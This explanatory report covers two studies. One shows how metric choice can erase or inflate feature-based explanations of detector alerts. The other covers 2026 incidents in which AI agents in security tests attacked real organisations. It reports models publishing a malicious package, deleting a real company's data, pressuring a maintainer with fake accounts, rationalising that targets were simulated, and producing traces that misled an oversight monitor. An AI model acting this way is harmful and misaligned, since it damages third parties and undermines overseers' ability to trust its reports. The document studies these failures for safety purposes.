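| General models, real security logs | 18 | 2–7% | −1% to 2% | 11% | 36 of 36 |

In 33 of the 34 runs, moving the metric by at most 18% of the distance between the standard metrics removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random moves of the same size left most of the effect in place, and moving the same distance towards the other standard metric changed it by no more than 8%. An auditor who relied on these ordinary checks would have called the results robust.

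The exception was the Gemma detector, whose effect was only −0.0001 per token and barely distinguishable from zero. Its large tipping radius therefore doesn't count in its favor, because an effect can be robust and still be too small to explain anything.

The evidence is much stronger for general models than for detectors. General models account for 26 of the runs and 50 of the 52 results that were clearly erased. In most of those runs, Angdembay chose features for their effect on the model's predictions, so those features were not explanations of an alert. Among the detectors, only Qwen3-8B gave a clear result, and that run was exploratory. When Angdembay retrained the 3B detector from three new random starting points, the earlier finding held in one version. The other two had too few days with a measurable effect to test it.

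What counts as "small" also depends on how one measures distance. For Gemma on web text, the two standard metrics differ by a factor of 65,000 in the relative sizes they give some changes. Moving even 17% of that distance, on a logarithmic scale, can change a relative size by a factor of 6.5. For the Qwen3-8B detector, that factor was only 1.2. The worst-case metric also changes every neuron's weight by the full amount allowed. In a few cases, the total Euclidean distance across all neurons put it farther from the starting metric than the other standard metric was.

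The CERT workers and incidents are simulated. Angdembay also used real logs, but only to test how much the control depends on the metric, and did not study whether any explanation helped an analyst.

### What an auditor should infer

An honest auditor would not choose the worst-case metric by accident, because it weights thousands of neurons in a pattern that no general principle would suggest. The two standard metrics nearly always gave the same direction for the effect, and for most runs their estimates of its size differed by less than half. A small tipping radius is therefore not evidence that the effect is false.

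Angdembay compares the measure to the E-value in medical statistics, which estimates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a link between, say, a drug and an illness. A low E-value is a reason to look for such a cause, but not proof that one exists. Metrics are less worrying in one respect, because an auditor chooses them, whereas nobody chooses the hidden causes of an illness.

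The choice of metric also matters when the person choosing has an interest in the answer. A vendor could look at the outcome and then pick a metric that makes the features seem about twice as important, as in the top row of the two-neuron example. Someone who wanted to discredit the detector could pick one that makes the same effect disappear. Either could then report that the result survived random checks. Fixing the metric in advance prevents both from choosing it to suit the outcome they want.

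A single pass mark for the tipping radius would be a mistake. ‖*c*‖₁ sums small sensitivities across all neurons, so a model with more neurons can have a smaller radius even if no single weight matters much. If an effect of 4 depends on 400 neurons, each with a rate of 0.05, the sum is 20 and the radius is 0.4. With 4,000 such neurons, the radius is 0.04. The measure is most useful for comparing explanations of the same model at the same layer.

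The tipping radius is a secondary problem for the Qwen3-8B explanation. The simpler comparison of incident days with normal days, which did not depend on the choice of metric, had already undermined the claim that the five features represent insider behaviour.

### What to report with an explanation

Angdembay proposes that anyone who uses internal features to explain an alert should report:

- which parts of the record the score counts, and which other parts the model can still use
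- how well the score ranks each worker's own days, separately from its ranking of all workers together
- which workers' days the features were compared with, and whether one person accounts for most of a feature's activity
- how the control was built, with its metric fixed before the outcome was known
- the tipping radius, and how much the effect changes under random metrics
- which cases have no explanation because no valid control exists

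Nobody has tested whether these disclosures would lead to better decisions, but some would be informative. For a detector built from Llama-3.2-1B, Angdembay could construct valid controls for only 3 of 600 days. If a company published only those three explanations, readers would not know that the method had failed for the other 597 days.

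## Inspecting security agents that attacked real systems

An agent that breaks into networks may take thousands of actions in a single run, whereas an insider-threat detector gives one score for each day. An inspector has to work out what the agent was trying to do and which facts its decisions depended on. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests, and the investigators used several methods to inspect the same events.

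Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. All four models were general-purpose and ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

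Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional one, which had almost the same name, and copied and deleted the real company's user data. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into a stranger's nearby system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders after failing to quit an exercise it could no longer complete.

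In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their traces. By September, it thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. For an inspector, a belief is an internal state that represents the targets as real or simulated and affects what the model does. Mythos 5 might have been sincerely mistaken, its reasoning might have been biased towards continuing, or its trace might have contradicted its internal state.

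### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July search covered 141,006 runs, and Anthropic identified six of them as part of three incidents. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and found the Opus 4.6 incident in the missed set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to show how many others the search would miss. A better test would add transcripts of invented incidents, some with persuasive excuses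 in their traces, and count how many the search caught.

### What the traces recorded

Anthropic mainly read the trace before each action. In one trace, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups seemed to belong to the real internet. In the next, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

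To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the investigators showed each result to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original traces, the model had described 72% as part of the simulation, had not addressed whether 27% were real, and had clearly called only three (1%) real. Since three results make up 1%, these percentages must cover only a few hundred of the run's roughly 1,900 actions.

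The gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the separate copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone who has read it should discount the first realistic result. Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount:

odds of "real" after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if real / chance if simulated)

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each result is independently four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability rises to about 4% after one result, 39% after three, and 91% after five. A detailed simulation would reproduce many of the same signs, which would slow the rise. But a model weighing the evidence fairly should still have become less sure that it was in a simulation as the run went on.

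Traces can also mislead monitors that read them. Anthropic tested a monitor, built from Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the traces led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the investigators removed the traces and left only the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%. The trace had the opposite effect in the research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Running such a monitor once with the trace and once without would guard against both problems.

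### Questioning the model

The investigators also questioned the models. They cut off a saved transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and recorded the model's answer. They could repeat this at many points in a run and vary the wording of the question.

Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to roughly 15% by about action 250, then to near zero after the first compaction, when the agent replaced its full history with a summary to save space. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40% and settled around 30%. For most of the run, the model acknowledged possible real effects less often even as evidence that the internet was real accumulated. The abrupt changes after each compaction also suggest that the summaries affected what the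 model later said about its situation.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that the operators would not read the answer (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than at other times (17%), but that difference is too small to support strong conclusions.

Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of harm, and the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without receiving new evidence.

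These answers can't all be honest reports of one stable belief, but the model wasn't necessarily hiding one. It generates a new answer from the transcript each time, so an answer may be a plausible account of the run rather than a report of a state the model was in during it.

The investigators told the research model that it had explained away evidence of the real internet, then asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed in every answer, and fully agreed in 60% of them. Because the question contained the criticism, this agreement is poor evidence that the model had noticed its own bias. Making the same criticism after a run with sound reasoning would show how readily the model agrees.

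Opus 4.7 gave more useful answers. In 89% of its answers, it said its target was a real company, and in 75% it said it had permission to access the company's system. When the investigators asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had none. It had identified the target correctly but had hardly considered whether it was allowed to attack the company.

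### Replaying a run with clearer facts

A replay tests the model's actions without relying on its explanation of them. The investigators take a transcript up to a chosen point, change a fact, and run the model from there many times. Another model simulates the results of its commands, so nothing reaches a real system. If clearer evidence that the target is real makes the model stop, its behaviour depended on that evidence.

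| Model | Change to the transcript | What the investigators counted | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Technical signs that the internet was real | Actions outside its sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record of a long-established business | Any access to the real system | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | Any access to the real system | 69% | 23% |
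| Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | Any access to the real system | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Backing down within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour matched its answers. Its answers already described the target as real, so more evidence of that did not change its behaviour, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row, in which case 69% and 67% differ by one replay.

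The technical signs raised the share of traces in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued just as often. In one trace, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after acknowledging that the site was either real or a very complete simulation.

A more explicit edit, which added one line stating that the host was on the public internet, worked better. With that line, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. Whether the target was real therefore did affect its behaviour, but only when the answer was unambiguous.

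In replays, Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder to stay within the named systems. A reminder immediately before the model's next turn stopped it in 90% of replays, but the figure fell to 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

Replays can also show when good behaviour was partly luck. The research model stopped attacking a real company after recognising its name, but when investigators replayed the run from that moment, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or 43%. If continuing through one set of ten actions made it likely to continue through the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is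 closer to the truth.

The research model's written statements influenced its actions. It backed down in every replay when the investigators began its trace with a statement that the target was real, in 14% of replays after a neutral opening, and in none after a statement that the target was simulated. When given permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The lack of an acceptable way out probably contributed to the attack.

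Most of these replays began after the model had already started acting harmfully, so their rates do not measure how often it would start. Anthropic also used language models to classify the results. It is more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts than in any single percentage.

### Reading the agent's activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5's internal state differed from its trace. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a paragraph describing what an activation represents. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

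The investigators used the T-lens to look for words of uncertainty in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. The T-lens detected such words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the text contained no hedging. The investigators also applied the NLA to 234 actions whose traces described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real, while the nearby text neither used the word "real" nor questioned whether it was. In one case, the trace mentioned a simulated payment page and the NLA's description mentioned a real one.

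Anthropic also used the NLA to examine 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA readings repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA readings each described rationalising in ten or more tokens.

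Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the statements did not fully reflect the model's internal state. An NLA can invent details, and the T-lens only scores single words. Descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", may also simply describe the text, because in those answers the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

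The 19% also needs a baseline, which the investigators could get by running the NLA on exercises that were offline and counting how often its output still described something as real. If that happened for 15% of similar passages, false positives would account for most of the 19%.

Even a clear difference would show only an association, in Angdembay's terms. To show dependence, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of "real" and see whether the attack stopped.

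The readings from the research model were weaker still. The NLA found a consistent sign of rationalising at one point in the run, after the model established that its connection was real. Otherwise, neither tool found evidence in the traces that the model had hidden doubts or an unstated belief that the environment was real. When asked what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it continued its task. The NLA found a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of the 210 and no reliable sign in answers where the model stopped. This comparison can't rule out the harmless explanation, because answers where the model stopped contain no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe.

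### The UK institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July, though this time the internet access was deliberate. It ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

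XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited the use of a network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to attack through the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions.

In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that nobody was harmed.

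Anthropic also replayed this run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that Mythos 5's rate fell to 13% when the investigators edited its notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack had started, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it received explicit evidence that the developers were real.

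*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports different replays by the institute's own team, who edited the summary from which the model continued. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

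These results seem to conflict with the fall from 83% to 13%, but the replays began at different stages. Anthropic gave its warning before the attack, while Järviniemi and colleagues started when the model was about to submit the malicious code. By then the plan was well advanced, and evidence also had little effect at that stage in Anthropic's later replays.

Six of the seven models in the UK comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The wording of the question affects this result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

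The UK team also examined the arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that it considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Mythos 5 produced more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models. The arguments all favoured the conclusion that would let it continue, and the researchers call this motivated reasoning.

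### Why newer models behaved better

In 100 simulated security exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's own simulation found a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including breaking into a third party's system, and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

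According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for its explanation. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company released a version trained without these exercises, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained two versions from the same halfway point. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged 2.8 in the version with more of these exercises and 4.1 in the final Mythos 5.

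However, Anthropic measured both averages in simulated tests, so the extra exercises might also have taught the model to recognise tests of its restraint. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's traces in only 2% of the UK runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' traces. The two explanations could both be true, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

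A model may attack more freely when it thinks its targets are fake, although it may hold back when it thinks someone is testing whether it will attack. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the UK runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

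Researchers with access to the weights could try to separate the explanations by finding and suppressing an internal representation of "this is an alignment test". If the newer models then attacked as often as Mythos 5, recognition of the test would explain most of the improvement. As a control, the researchers could suppress other directions by a similar amount.

### Weighing the three readings

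A sincere mistake about whether the host was real explains part of what Mythos 5 did. It had been told that there was no internet access, and many of its training environments were simulations. A direct statement that the host was real also stopped it from using its original route, which suggests that its belief about this affected its behavior. But the mistake does not explain why it acknowledged possible harm less often as the evidence grew, or why it withdrew concessions when someone asked it to justify continuing.

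Reasoning biased towards continuing the task fits these results better, and both organisations favour this explanation. The bias need not be deliberate, because a model may favour arguments that let it finish the task without also representing the opposite conclusion as true. Anthropic found no evidence in the traces that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Mythos 5 may instead have learned to conclude that things are simulated whenever it is unsure, whether or not that helps it finish the task. In both incidents, that conclusion also allowed it to continue, so a bias towards simulation would look the same as a bias towards continuing. Either bias could also explain the invalid arguments. A replay could separate the two by reversing the incentive, for example by telling the model to carry out a harmless maintenance task only if a server is real, and to stop if it is simulated.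 A model that habitually assumes simulation would stop too often, while one biased towards continuing would find reasons to call the server real.

The idea that Mythos 5 internally represented its targets as real while calling them simulated has the weakest support. It rests mainly on the NLA and T-lens readings and the more candid answers to supposedly private questions. Testing it would require experiments on activations. Researchers could train a probe on runs where the model had been told explicitly whether its targets were real, check the probe on new runs, and apply it to the incident. They could then alter the representation the probe found. If strengthening the representation of "simulated" made the model attack more often while its trace stayed the same, the model would have been using information missing from its trace.

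### Who has checked the findings

Anthropic examined its own model, and only Anthropic has published readings of the model's activations. A developer has an interest in finding that a failure was limited and that its newer models are better. But Anthropic's September assessment was harsher than its July account. The company also published the full transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could check its interpretation of the traces, though they can't repeat the activation readings.

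The UK institute provides a partial check. Its researchers had full reasoning traces and reached similar conclusions about biased reasoning using their own replays. But they lacked details of the training, worked closely with Anthropic, and discussed findings with it throughout. The institute was also examining an incident in its own tests.

METR's review should be more independent. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.
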